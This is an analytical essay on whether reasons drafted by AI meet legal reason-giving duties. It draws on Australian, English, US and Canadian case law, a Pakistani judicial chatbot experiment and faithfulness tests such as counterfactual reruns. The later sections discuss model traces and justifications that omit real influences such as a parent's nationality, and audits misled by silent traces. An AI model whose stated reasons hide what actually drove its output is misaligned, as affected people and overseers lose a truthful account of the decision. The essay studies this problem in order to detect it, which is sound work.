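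Anthropic says that summaries preserve the benefits of reasoning while preventing misuse. Each response also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer sends this copy back to continue a conversation, and Anthropic's server decrypts it. A municipality could therefore keep the trace in its files without being able to read it. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not help either, because several recent Claude models can refuse.

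Sometimes there is no trace to summarise. Claude can skip the reasoning stage for a simple request. OpenAI lets developers set how much effort a model puts into reasoning, and some models accept "none" as a setting. Two municipalities could therefore use the same model for the same kind of case, with only one of them getting a trace.

Summarizing a trace for display can also lose information. Young's comparison of traces and answers does not measure this loss, which could be larger or smaller because a summary is a different text with a different purpose. If the trace mentioned the colleague's note and then went through the conditions in section 87, the summary might reasonably report only the conditions. The caseworker would then be unable to tell from the summary whether there had been a note.

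## Can a judge or official adopt reasons written by an AI?

The caseworker still signs the letter to the parent, however much of the model's reasoning she can see. Most AI systems in courts and public authorities also leave the last step to a person. Her signature makes the municipality answerable for the letter, just as the US government was answerable for the answers DOGE took from ChatGPT. Signing alone does not satisfy an authorship requirement, under which she must also have considered the case and formed the reasons.

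### The duty to consider a case in person

Australian courts have explained what considering a case involves. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), Aboriginal women opposed a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. Their documents explaining why the area was sacred were to be read only by women, so the minister, a man, had a female adviser read them. A statute required him to consider such representations, and the Federal Court held that he had not done so. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) quotes two of the judges. Justice Burchett accepted that the minister could get help in finding out what the documents said, but he could not "simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others". Justice Kiefel thought that a minister who reads only a summary is considering someone else's view of the representations.

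The Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017) concerned two long-term residents with links to motorcycle gangs. In December 2016, the court set aside the minister's decisions to cancel their visas and ordered their release. About four hours later, while both men were still in detention, the minister cancelled the visas again under a power that only he personally could use. He argued that he could rely on his department's summaries and already knew something of both cases, but he gave no evidence about how he had decided. The court found that he had spent at most 43 minutes on the two cases, which involved more than 700 pages of material. It held that this was too short for the "active intellectual process" the law required, and set the decisions aside. *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits* (Donnelly,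 2018) criticises other parts of the judgment but agrees with this conclusion.

Later cases allow ministers more help than these two suggest. In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the High Court of Australia unanimously held that a minister personally deciding whether to restore a man's visa did not have to read the man's own representations. The minister could rely on his department's summary and, as the law firm Norman Waterhouse's *Does a decision maker need to read all relevant documents* notes, adopt the reasons the department had drafted. The summary must be accurate and include all the material facts, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making*. In a 2017 case, the Federal Court of Australia had already dismissed an appeal where a minister had signed his department's draft reasons unchanged.

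An Australian minister can therefore read someone else's summary and then sign reasons that someone else wrote. This does not settle whether a model could write those reasons. The legal news service Benchmark (2024) reports that the *McQueen* court treated the department's collective knowledge as the minister's own. A model's output is not obviously part of that knowledge, at least until an official has checked it. The minister also needs an accurate summary, so if a model writes it, someone has to check it against the file.

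Help can also turn into delegation. In *Davis* (2023), officials screened requests for the minister's personal intervention and passed on only those they considered exceptional. The High Court found that this left officials to make part of a decision that only the minister could make. The law firm HWL Ebsworth contrasts this with permissible advice. A model that selected which files reached the minister could create the same problem, even if he studied every file he received.

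### Fettered discretion in England, explanation in the United States

English law generally allows civil servants to decide in a minister's name, so it matters less which individual considered the case. But under the rule against fettering discretion, whoever decides must actually use the discretion Parliament granted. An authority may follow a policy as long as it remains willing to make exceptions. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the Board of Trade refused the company grants for many gas cylinders bought at about £20 each, because its policy excluded items costing less than £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because the board had been prepared to listen to arguments for an exception.

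*Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970) is closer to the problem of AI recommendations. The housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on good farmland solely because the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. An official who refuses every application that a model marks "refuse" would be in much the same position. Pasquale cites the administrative lawyer Yee-Fui Ng's view that English and Australian courts could use this rule against officials who rely too heavily on technology. Ng adds that American law has no such doctrine.

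In the first *Morgan* case (1936), the US Supreme Court firmly required officials to consider cases personally. It said that "the one who decides must hear", although assistants could sift and analyse the evidence. A later *Morgan* ruling made it very hard to question officials about whether they had considered a case themselves. Under the *State Farm* test, judges instead ask mainly whether the agency has articulated a satisfactory explanation. Pasquale thinks the word "articulate" implies thought as well as text, but that reads a lot into one verb. Judges applying the test would seldom discover that an official had signed a coherent AI draft unread.

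### Judges who copied a party's draft

Judges have long adopted reasons drafted by lawyers. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985), a US Supreme Court case, the only woman among eight applicants to manage a city's recreation facilities claimed sex discrimination after the selection committee chose a man. The trial judge announced in a short memorandum that the city had discriminated against her, set out his essential findings, and asked her lawyers to draft fuller ones. He let the city object to the draft, then issued findings that differed considerably from it.

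The appeal court examined these findings with particular suspicion because of how the judge had prepared them, and reversed the judgment. The Supreme Court restored it. It said that even findings a judge copies word for word are the court's own, and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. It criticised such copying, but emphasised that this judge had supplied the framework and heard the city's objections. It saw no reason to doubt that the findings were "the judge's own considered conclusions".

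Lower courts have been less tolerant when a judge copies the whole opinion. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) collects many of these cases. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a federal appeal court refused to accept an opinion that was essentially one side's draft. The court described opinions as proof to the parties that the judge had "actively wrestled with their claims". In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), another appeal court reviewed the decision of a judge who had adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, including its typing errors. The winner pointed to 94 places where the judge had changed the text. The court concluded that the judge had at least read the brief, but it still considered the resulting findings inadequate.

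*Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al*, decided by the Supreme Court of Canada in 2013, concerned a baby who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge held three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for about $4 million. In 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his judgment, he reproduced the family's written submissions without acknowledging it. The provincial appeal court ordered a new trial because it was not satisfied that he had reached his own conclusions.

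The Supreme Court disagreed. It presumed that the judge had done his job, and required the defendants to produce cogent evidence that he had not. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013) reprints passages in which Chief Justice McLachlin asks whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would conclude that the judge "did not put her mind to the issues". Acknowledging the source would not have shown that the judge had considered the issues, because a judge can credit a passage without thinking about it. This judge had rejected some of the family's submissions and changed the damages, which suggested that he had thought about the case. The Supreme Court still found serious errors in the copied reasoning and left only one of the five defendants liable.

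English judges reached a similar result that year, though more reluctantly. In *Crinion v IG Markets*, the trial judge had written his judgment by editing the Word file of the winning side's closing speech, and 94% of the judgment came from that file. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism* (2013) quotes Lord Justice Underhill calling this "thoroughly bad practice". The appeal still failed because the remaining text showed just enough engagement with the losing side's arguments.

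In *R. v. Teskey* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada presumed that a judge's reasons reflect the reasoning that led to the decision, but it treated this presumption as rebuttable. The trial judge had delivered his reasons more than eleven months after announcing the convictions, and the court ordered a new trial.

### How an AI draft differs from a party's draft

These cases make it hard to argue that a judge can never adopt text from a model. If 321 copied paragraphs do not invalidate a judgment, a paragraph from a chatbot does not do so merely because of its source. The judge must still have considered the evidence and reached the conclusion herself. *Anderson* also suggests a sensible order of work, in which she could decide the case, write down her essential findings and only then ask the model to expand them, as the trial judge in that case did with the lawyers.

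An AI draft has the advantage of being less partisan than a winning party's brief, but the safeguards in the copying cases depended on facts that are usually missing when a model writes the draft. In *Anderson*, the city saw the proposed findings and could object. The parties normally don't see a model's draft, though a court could show it to both sides before giving judgment. In *Crinion*, the losers could prove the copying because they had the original speech. A party who suspects that a model wrote the judgment has nothing to compare it with unless the court keeps the draft and discloses it. In civil law countries, the secrecy of deliberations may prevent that disclosure.

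The text of a judgment is also weaker evidence that the judge considered the case independently if an AI may have written it. A judgment copied from one side's submissions often neglects the losing side's arguments, which was the main complaint in *Crinion*. But a model can easily write a judgment that rejects some submissions and changes the damages, the features that reassured the Canadian Supreme Court.

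The judge's own work would be better evidence. A note of her findings, dated before the draft, would show that she had reached a view without it. A record of her changes to the draft would show that she had read it, but not that she had weighed the arguments, as with the judge's 94 edits to the brief in *Andre*. A court could not treat a lack of edits as proof of neglect, because a judge might study the draft carefully and agree with every word.

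### The Nevada tool and the withdrawn federal orders

In November 2025, Pasquale described a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool would use the hearing transcript and documents to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and would supply its analysis. A referee, the official who rules on the appeal, would review the tool's output and, if she agreed, sign and issue the decision. If she disagreed, she would revise the tool's document and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The department expected the time for a ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes.

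Five minutes is very little time to check a contested case, and 43 minutes was not enough for the Australian minister to consider two. The situations are not fully comparable, since a Nevada referee who has conducted the hearing already knows the evidence. The procedure itself is more worrying, because agreeing requires only a signature, while disagreeing means rewriting the decision and prompting an investigation. This gives a busy referee a reason to agree. Her mistakes could also be difficult to correct, because a Nevada court may not substitute its own view for the referee's. If the model misreads the transcript and she doesn't notice the error, the court may defer to a finding that no person made.

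In 2025, two American federal judges issued orders that their staff had drafted with generative AI. The orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. The judges later told a senator that an intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search service. Both courts had issued the drafts before the usual checks, and the judges withdrew the orders.

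The lawyers in these cases noticed the mistakes because they knew who the parties were and could look up the law. Checking citations and facts would have prevented this embarrassment, but it would not have ensured that a judge had weighed the arguments.

### Pasquale and Samaha on rubber stamps

Pasquale argues that in many circumstances officials should have a duty to think about a case themselves. He makes an exception for simple decisions with low stakes, such as a fine for running a red light caught on camera or a fishing licence, provided that people can appeal to a person. For other decisions, he wants a human to form the reasons in response to the arguments of the person affected.

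Judges and ministers have always used clerks, but Pasquale argues that this does not justify adopting reasons written by an AI. He says a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has experienced, whereas a model predicts words and cannot understand what losing unemployment benefits would mean for the claimant. He also relies on *Tickner* to argue that the comparison with clerks is irrelevant, because the decision-maker must engage with the actual submissions whoever prepared the summary.

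Pasquale's second argument is weaker after *McQueen*, which he does not discuss, because the High Court allowed a minister to rely on an accurate summary even when the result was in effect deportation. His first argument supports keeping a person in charge of the decision, but it does not show that that person must write the reasons. A referee who understands the claimant's situation can approve a model's paragraph for reasons of her own. Pasquale's case is strongest where the law requires a judgement about a person, such as whether a witness was honest or whether hardship justifies an exception. A referee who only reads the model's conclusion has not made that judgement.

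The law professor Adam Samaha defends some rubber-stamping. In his article "Rubber Stamps", as quoted by Pasquale, he argues that it can produce decisions of decent quality at a tolerable cost, or be a second-best response to legal constraints and too much work. If a municipality has a reliable first reviewer and a thousand routine files, a second full review of each may delay help for everyone and correct very few mistakes. The caseworker might do more good by spending her time on the difficult files.

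Samaha also considers "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials had thought about their decisions. He doubts they would work well. An auditor would have to define rubber-stamping and then prove it, even random audits cost money, and the people who could impose them often don't want them.

His defence works best when only the correctness of the result matters and somebody has measured the first reviewer's accuracy. It does not justify a referee ignoring a statute that requires her own judgement. If a legislature thinks routine cases no longer need that judgement, it can openly authorise automated decisions.

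### A field experiment with Pakistani judges

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested what happens when working judges receive a chatbot. With Pakistan's judiciary, they built JudgeGPT, which combined OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a collection of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts to three groups:

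| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Six lectures on using the tool in court work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of the tool. Judges who received it submitted about 212 more prompts each than the control group, while those who had the tool but took only the general course submitted about 25 more.

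Districts with a larger share of judges in the targeted group resolved more cases. At the median share, about 20% of judges, the gain was roughly 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. The researchers had court statistics for only one year after the first group's training and could not yet see how often higher courts overturned the judgments.

To assess quality, a GPT model compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons in the targeted group and 42% in the control group. Because a language model might favour text that another language model helped to write, two Pakistani lawyers also compared a sample without knowing which opinion came first. Their combined verdict matched the model's 70.6% of the time. The lawyers agreed with each other only 73.0% of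 the time, so the model was about as reliable as a second lawyer.

The chat logs are the most direct evidence about authorship. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing or editing the text, much like the judge in *Anderson*. In another fifth, judges handed over more of the substance by asking the chatbot what the right decision was, or by having it produce reasoning or a whole order with little input of their own. Targeted training seemed to move judges towards reaching their own conclusion first and then asking for help with the text.

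Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use the tool as an autonomous decision-maker. That fairly describes most prompts, but a fifth is a lot when the task is deciding cases. The figure counts prompts, not judgments, and the study did not measure how thoroughly judges checked the answers. Some may have asked for a draft order and then rewritten or rejected it. The experiment gives Samaha's side some support, because output rose without a visible loss of quality. It also suggests that appeal rates are a poor way to detect breaches of an authorship requirement, since a litigant who receives a well-written judgment may not know that the judge asked a chatbot how to decide.

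### Whether the public notices a careless review

Public distrust could in theory push courts to take human review seriously. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, or a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

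Participants thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than decisions by a human. Adding a human reviewer closed this gap overall, even when the reviewer gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

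A court that wanted to preserve its reputation would therefore have little reason to fund more than a brief review. But the participants were rating decisions in an experiment, and the parent who has lost her income may care much more than they did about whether the caseworker opened the doctor's letter.

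## Which legal requirements can faithfulness research help to meet?

Faithfulness research tests whether a model's text reflects what produced its output. The findings matter a great deal for some legal requirements but are irrelevant to others. For example, testing a model cannot show whether a caseworker opened a doctor's letter.

### What a faithfulness result adds to each requirement

Faithfulness research helps little with requirements about the content of reasons, because a reader can check the content without knowing how the software works. The civil law "principle of motivation", as described in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025), requires a decision to connect its legal grounds to the facts. A reader can check this by comparing the decision letter with the law and the case file. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) made a similar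 check of 25 statements that online platforms had filed in an EU database to explain why they had restricted content. In 18 of them, there was no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule.

Faithfulness research can help most with the requirement that the stated reasons be the actual grounds for the decision. Brandes points out that a false record can pass every formal check, so evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones has to come from outside the text. Hint tests and similar experiments provide such evidence about a model. However, the model's grounds are the municipality's grounds only if no official formed her own grounds for the decision.

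Faithfulness research can partly help to meet the timing requirement. Suppose the municipality saves the reasoning trace at 10:02 and the caseworker signs the refusal at 10:15. The log shows that the reason existed before the decision, whereas with a record written later, Brandes notes, a reader cannot tell an accurate account from a rationalisation. But the log does not show that the caseworker relied on that reason, because the trace may also contain reasons she rejected. The model may also have settled on its answer before writing most of the trace. On easy questions, Boppana and colleagues could predict a model's answer from the start of its trace, so the rest may only be a justification of that answer.

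Faithfulness research does not help to meet the authorship requirement, because even a perfectly faithful trace would describe the model's work without showing whether the caseworker did any. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that reason-giving works mainly by putting pressure on a human decision-maker, which a machine does not feel. They identify four functions of reason-giving and conclude that AI explanations for the people affected serve only one well, strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They consider this dangerous because a convincing explanation can lead people to accept a bad decision.

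### The dispute over motivating reasons

Legal scholars disagree about whether the actual reasons behind a decision matter legally. The main critics of unexplainable systems are Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*. Slosser and Olsen (2025) reply to them in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*.

Both sides agree that the law calls for reasons that justify a decision, and that a description of neurons or model parameters would not help the parent. They also agree that human brains are opaque at this physical level.

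They differ over motivating reasons, which are the considerations a person acts on because they believe these favour the action. Sarid and Ben-Zvi give the example of a lactose-intolerant woman who refuses a piece of cake because she wrongly thinks it contains milk. Her belief motivates her, though nothing about the cake supports her choice. Motivating reasons are close to what Silveira calls reasons of discovery. Sarid and Ben-Zvi claim that administrative law examines these reasons, and cite the American census case as proof. They go too far in saying that the Supreme Court looked only at motivating reasons, since Chief Justice Roberts also held that the evidence could support the citizenship question, but he did reject an adequate reason because it was not the real reason for the decision.

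Slosser and Olsen deny that motivation has this role. In their view, a person's motives may have nothing to do with what legally justifies the decision, and "what matters is the quality of the justificatory reasons, and only that". If any motivation counts, it is the institution's. A caseworker who has to elaborate on the refusal reconstructs the municipality's reasons and leaves out her own.

The two sides also disagree about whether people differ from machines in how they give reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that officials sometimes give false reasons, knowingly or not, but say that people can usually report what motivated them and that courts can investigate bad faith. An inscrutable algorithm gives a prediction without reasons. They conclude that using one has a "normative cost", although they think greater accuracy will often outweigh it. Slosser and Olsen conclude that a model can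 satisfy the law if it justifies decisions as well as people do.

The disagreement is partly a misunderstanding. Slosser and Olsen treat motivation as private to an individual, but their opponents say that complex organisations can have motivating reasons too. One can ask, without examining anybody's psychology, whether the municipality refused because the illness was mild or because the budget had run out. The two sides also have different technology in mind. Sarid and Ben-Zvi discuss systems that output a score predicting reoffending or loan defaults. A language model writes reasons as fluently as any official, so the complaint that AI gives no reasons does not apply to it. The question is whether those reasons produced the result.

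Neither side describes every legal system correctly. French courts that accept a substitute ground, German courts reviewing decisions that leave the authority no choice, and courts of cassation come close to what Slosser and Olsen describe. The "actual path of reasoning" in Australia's *Wingfoot* case, the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and the Danish duty to give truthful reasons support their critics. The Danish duty is a problem for Slosser and Olsen in the country where they work, because a truthful letter has to do more than justify the result. *Chenery* doesn't clearly support either side, since it holds an agency to the grounds it gave, whether or not the agency believed them.

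### The administrative Turing test

Slosser and Olsen would evaluate explanations with an "administrative Turing test", in which a caseworker and an AI system each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official receives both drafts without knowing who or what wrote them, picks the more convincing one and finalises it. The system then learns from the final decision. A simpler version splits cases at random between human and AI drafting, so that people keep writing some decisions from scratch and the practice can adapt, for example when doctors start to diagnose an illness differently.

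This is a good way to test content. It may also help with authorship, because an official who has to choose between two drafts has more reason to read them than one who only has to sign. But her choice only measures how plausible the drafts are. The two letters could be identical even if the human based one on the medical file and the AI based the other on the colleague's note saying "probably a refusal". The AI would pass, and the parent would be no closer to knowing why the system recommended a refusal. For Slosser and Olsen this does not matter as long as the letter justifies the result, but under Danish law's truthfulness rule it does if the official adopts the AI draft without forming her own view.

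### Judges leave out influences too

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, ran an experiment on judges that resembles a hint test. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly modified version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. According to MindBlog (2017), each judge's case included one of two weak precedents and one of two defendants, who differed in nationality, biography and attitude.

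The defendants' personal details were legally irrelevant, yet the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges focused on the precedent and on other legal and policy arguments, and did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

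Each judge decided only one version, so the experiment cannot show which judges the defendant swayed, or whether those judges noticed. With 32 judges, it could also have missed a modest effect of the precedent. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) later tested 299 judges from seven countries. The effect of precedent was again barely detectable, and the judges' written reasons differed between countries but not between civil law and common law.

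Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the American version of the case to GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The study tested only one case on a model that is now old, and other models have followed plainly irrelevant cues. Still, the result shows that a model's weaknesses can differ from a judge's, so it is hard to say in general whether models or judges give more faithful reasons.

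### Should the law demand more of AI?

One answer is that AI should only have to meet the human standard. If judges' reasons omit what influenced them, requiring only AI to disclose every influence would push authorities back towards human decision-makers, whose influences nobody measures. Slosser and Olsen add that people tend to explain their own behaviour after the fact, and that legal systems developed reviewable reasons partly because of this. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) argues that responsible automation could satisfy the existing principles of administrative law, and might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than agencies do now.

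The other answer is that the human standard depends on safeguards designed for people. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that lawyers can criticise an official's reasons because both think in broadly the same way. An official who knows that a court may look for bad faith also has a reason to be honest, which a model lacks. The law professor Bell thinks AI strains three norms of American administrative law: that agencies judge people individually by announced criteria, that rules are a rational means to their ends, and that outsiders can review decisions. Hendrickx's worry about how widely AI errors can spread also supports this answer.

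The best argument for a stricter rule is that a model is easier to test than a judge. Spamann and Klöhn needed 32 judges to detect an influence on the group, because a judge cannot decide the same case twice with a fresh mind. A municipality can run its model on the same file a hundred times, so it makes sense to require the authority to do such testing, even though nobody could require it of a judge. The letter to the parent can still follow the standard for content that applies to human decisions.

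### Rerunning the refusal

Such a test is called a counterfactual rerun. The tester changes one fact in the file, leaves the rest alone and sees whether the result changes. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, used this method on sentencing scenarios, varying details such as a person's occupation, employer or credentials. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set it out formally as a test of a reasoning trace:

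1. The model receives a prompt p, writes a trace c and gives an answer a.
2. The tester finds the factor that c presents as decisive and changes it to produce a new prompt, p′.
3. The model answers p′.
4. The score φ is 0 if the trace explains the difference between the two cases, and −1 if it does not.

Suppose the parent is a Polish citizen living in Denmark, and the reason given in both the trace and the letter is that the child's asthma is too mild to be "serious". The tester replaces the asthma with a severe heart defect and adjusts the hospital records to match, since contradictions in the file could affect the model's answer. The tester then restores the original file and changes only the parent's nationality, which section 87 does not mention. The tester runs each version 100 times to allow for variation between answers. All the figures in this example are invented.

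| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs (invented) |
|---|---|
| Asthma, Polish parent (the original) | 81 |
| Heart defect, Polish parent | 6 |
| Asthma, Danish parent | 62 |

The drop in refusals from 81 to 6 supports the reason stated in the letter, because the diagnosis clearly affected the result. If refusals had stayed near 81, the stated reason would have looked false, but not conclusively, because the model might have had a second sufficient ground for refusing, such as that the child did not need care at home. To test for that, the tester would have to change both facts together.

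The model also refused the Polish parent in 81 of 100 runs and the Danish parent in 62 of 100. Chance could shift that 19-point gap by about 12 points either way, so the effect of nationality is probably real but its size is uncertain. Suppose the rates were exact, and each run on the Polish parent's file were paired with a run on the Danish parent's file in which the model made the same random choices. Between 19 and 38 of the 81 refusals would then become grants. The minimum is the difference between 81 and 62, and the maximum is the number of grants in the Danish version. Nationality would therefore have decided between 23% and 47% of the Polish parent's refusals. More runs would make the rates more precise, but would not show whether nationality decided this particular refusal.

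The letter can give a real ground and still omit an unlawful influence. Equal numbers for both nationalities would not have ruled out such an influence, because a surname or a note about an interpreter could also have indicated nationality.

These results would be most useful under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), assuming the caseworker signed the draft unread and the decision counts as solely automated. The municipality could tell the parent that a more serious diagnosis would almost certainly have changed the decision, which is the kind of counterfactual the Court accepted. The nationality result would show that the letter did not fully describe what the system "actually applied".

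Under *Chenery*, the same results would prove much less. If an American federal agency had made the decision, a court would begin with the letter and the record. The diagnosis result would support a reason the agency had already given, but a later test could not add a new one. The nationality result would not show a breach of *Chenery*, because the agency would still be defending its original reason. The parent would have to claim discrimination or pretext, and Sarid and Ben-Zvi note that an algorithm never shows the "bad faith or improper behavior" that lets a court question officials. Her position would be stronger if the agency had run the test before deciding, because the result would then arguably belong in the record and the agency would have to explain why it had ignored the gap.

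In either case, a letter that names section 87 and explains why the asthma falls short formally satisfies a civil law duty to state grounds. The nationality result would be evidence that the letter was untruthful under Danish law, or that it omitted a ground that "moved" the authority under German law. A German court could still uphold the refusal if the law left no discretion. De Martim notes that Brazil's constitution voids judicial decisions that lack reasons. However, a judgment with full but false reasons does not look like one that lacks them.

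If the caseworker had studied the medical file and reached her own view, the reruns would describe only the draft. They could still give her a reason to reconsider whether the draft had influenced her.

### Separating "thinking" from "justifying"

Some researchers would ask a model for a good justification of its answer instead of an account of how it reached that answer. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) calls this "justifiable AI". Górski argues that a rejected borrower cannot do much with a list of mathematical weights and needs the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them. A Polish judge who relies on an expert must still justify the judgment, and a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise justify its decision. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves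 automated processing, a lower threshold than the GDPR's. Górski reads that right as covering a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. Both matter because a convincing justification could still misdescribe how the bank reached its decision.

In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted models to state a conclusion, set out the facts, defend the conclusion and then repeat it. The format comes partly from an American template for legal writing and resembles the German judgment style. They tested four fairly small open-weight models on 1,618 yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance. The models averaged 83.9% with this format, 80.9% when they gave only an answer, and 78.6% when told to think step by step. On the hearsay questions, they scored 54.5% with the new format, little better than guessing.

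When the researchers removed the instructions on structure, average accuracy fell to 51.0%, and on one task to 35.1%. A score that low on yes-or-no questions suggests the scoring may have missed some answers, so the format may have helped partly by making answers easier to find.

Qian and colleagues also report "faithfulness" scores, but the scores count legal or medical terms, phrases such as "based on", and specific details such as numbers and quotations. A model can include all of these without having used the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that their scores measure form and that a well-structured justification can make a wrong answer more convincing.

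As with Justin Fox's prompt for the humanities grants, putting the conclusion first makes the explanation a post-hoc rationale, at least for a model without a separate reasoning stage. This format can help a draft meet a content requirement, but it does not ensure that the stated reasons are the actual grounds for the conclusion. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also calls for legally valid justifications, but someone would still have to test whether those justifications reflect what produced the output.

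### GPT-5.4 on Strasbourg cases

Raina, Chalkidis, Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, studied how well a model justifies legal decisions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and national law from recent freedom of expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights, along with a list of the precedents the Court had cited. The model had to assess each case and predict whether the Court had found a violation. It received a basic prompt, an expert's description of the Court's four-step test, or a version of the test that it had derived from the Court's official guide.

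Three senior law students compared the model's assessments of 22 cases with the Court's own. The four steps are to determine whether the state interfered with free expression, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. The model included nearly all of these steps even with the basic prompt. The students rated its comprehensiveness at an average of 3.95 out of 5 with that prompt and 4.45 with the expert's instructions.

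The better reasons did not come with more accurate predictions. Accuracy was 82% with the basic prompt and 77% with each of the others, a difference of one case. Always predicting a violation would also have scored 77%. Across 60 rated assessments, comprehensiveness averaged 4.27 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong. The correlation was 0.08, so a reader could not have used these ratings to pick out the wrong predictions. However, a moderate link could easily have gone undetected, because the ratings clustered near the top of the scale and the students' agreement on exact scores was barely better than chance.

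One assessment of *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, said the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful, but did not decide the point. It relied on a lower Turkish court whose view the Constitutional Court had overturned. It also left out the practical argument that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies. A lawyer can find these faults by reading the text, without knowing what produced it. Using another model instead of a lawyer would be risky, because the study's three AI evaluators agreed with one another more than with the students.

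Raina and colleagues set the hidden reasoning aside as a scratchpad, comparable to the Court's undisclosed deliberations. They could hardly have tested it, because although the model used between about 1,700 and 3,550 tokens of hidden reasoning per case on average, the summary they received was empty half the time with the basic prompt. They warn that a fluent assessment does not guarantee that its stated reasons produced the decision. This is consistent with Olsen's view that the law needs only good justifications, but they also concede the factual point on which his critics rely. A municipality using such a model could not examine the hidden reasoning, but it could still rerun the model, which requires only the input and the answer.

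### Matching AI justifications to the requirements

The table considers each form of AI justification by itself, before an official has checked or adopted it.

| Requirement | Cited sources | Reasoning trace | Displayed summary | Post-hoc rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Partly met: they can identify the law and evidence, but do not connect them | Partly met: it may cover every point, but mixes them with abandoned ideas | Not met: it may leave out facts or the parties' arguments | Met if it covers the law, the facts and the main arguments, which a reader can check |
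| Actual grounds | Partly met if a test shows that the answer depended on the source | Partly met: it can reveal real influences but also omit them, and reruns can support or contradict it | Not met: it shortens a trace that may already be incomplete | Not met: the model writes it after the answer, and nothing ensures that it matches what produced the answer |
| Timing | Partly met if logged before the decision: this shows that the authority had the source, but not that it relied on it | Partly met if logged before the decision: the reason existed, but the authority may not have adopted it | Partly met if logged before the decision, with the same limit | Partly met if written before the official decides; not met if it first appears afterwards |
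| Authorship | Not met: choosing sources is not considering the case | Not met: it records the model's steps, not the official's | Not met: reading a summary does not show that she weighed the case | Not met: the model formed the reasons |

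## Where would an audit based on reasoning traces mislead a judge?

In a trace-based audit, an auditor checks an AI-assisted decision by reading the model's reasoning trace. This costs much less than rerunning the model a hundred times, so courts and authorities may prefer it. Suppose the Polish parent claims in court that the municipality refused her compensation because of her nationality. The caseworker signed the model's draft without reading it, and the municipality submits the trace as evidence. The trace contains six pages about the child's asthma and never mentions that the parent is Polish. The municipality's lawyer argues that nationality therefore played no part.

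### When the trace does not mention nationality

The strength of this argument depends on how often nationality changes the model's decisions, and on how often the trace says so when it does. Suppose that nationality changes 10% of decisions, that the trace acknowledges this in 40% of those cases, and that no trace ever blames nationality falsely. These figures are invented. In 1,000 files they give:

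| | Trace names nationality | Trace is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality changed the outcome | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Nationality did not change it | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The parent's file is one of the 960 with a silent trace. Nationality changed the outcome in 60 of them, so the probability that it did so in hers is 60/960, or about 6.3%. It was 10% before anyone read the trace. In general, if p is the probability before reading and s is the rate at which traces acknowledge the factor when it operates,

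P(influence | silence) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

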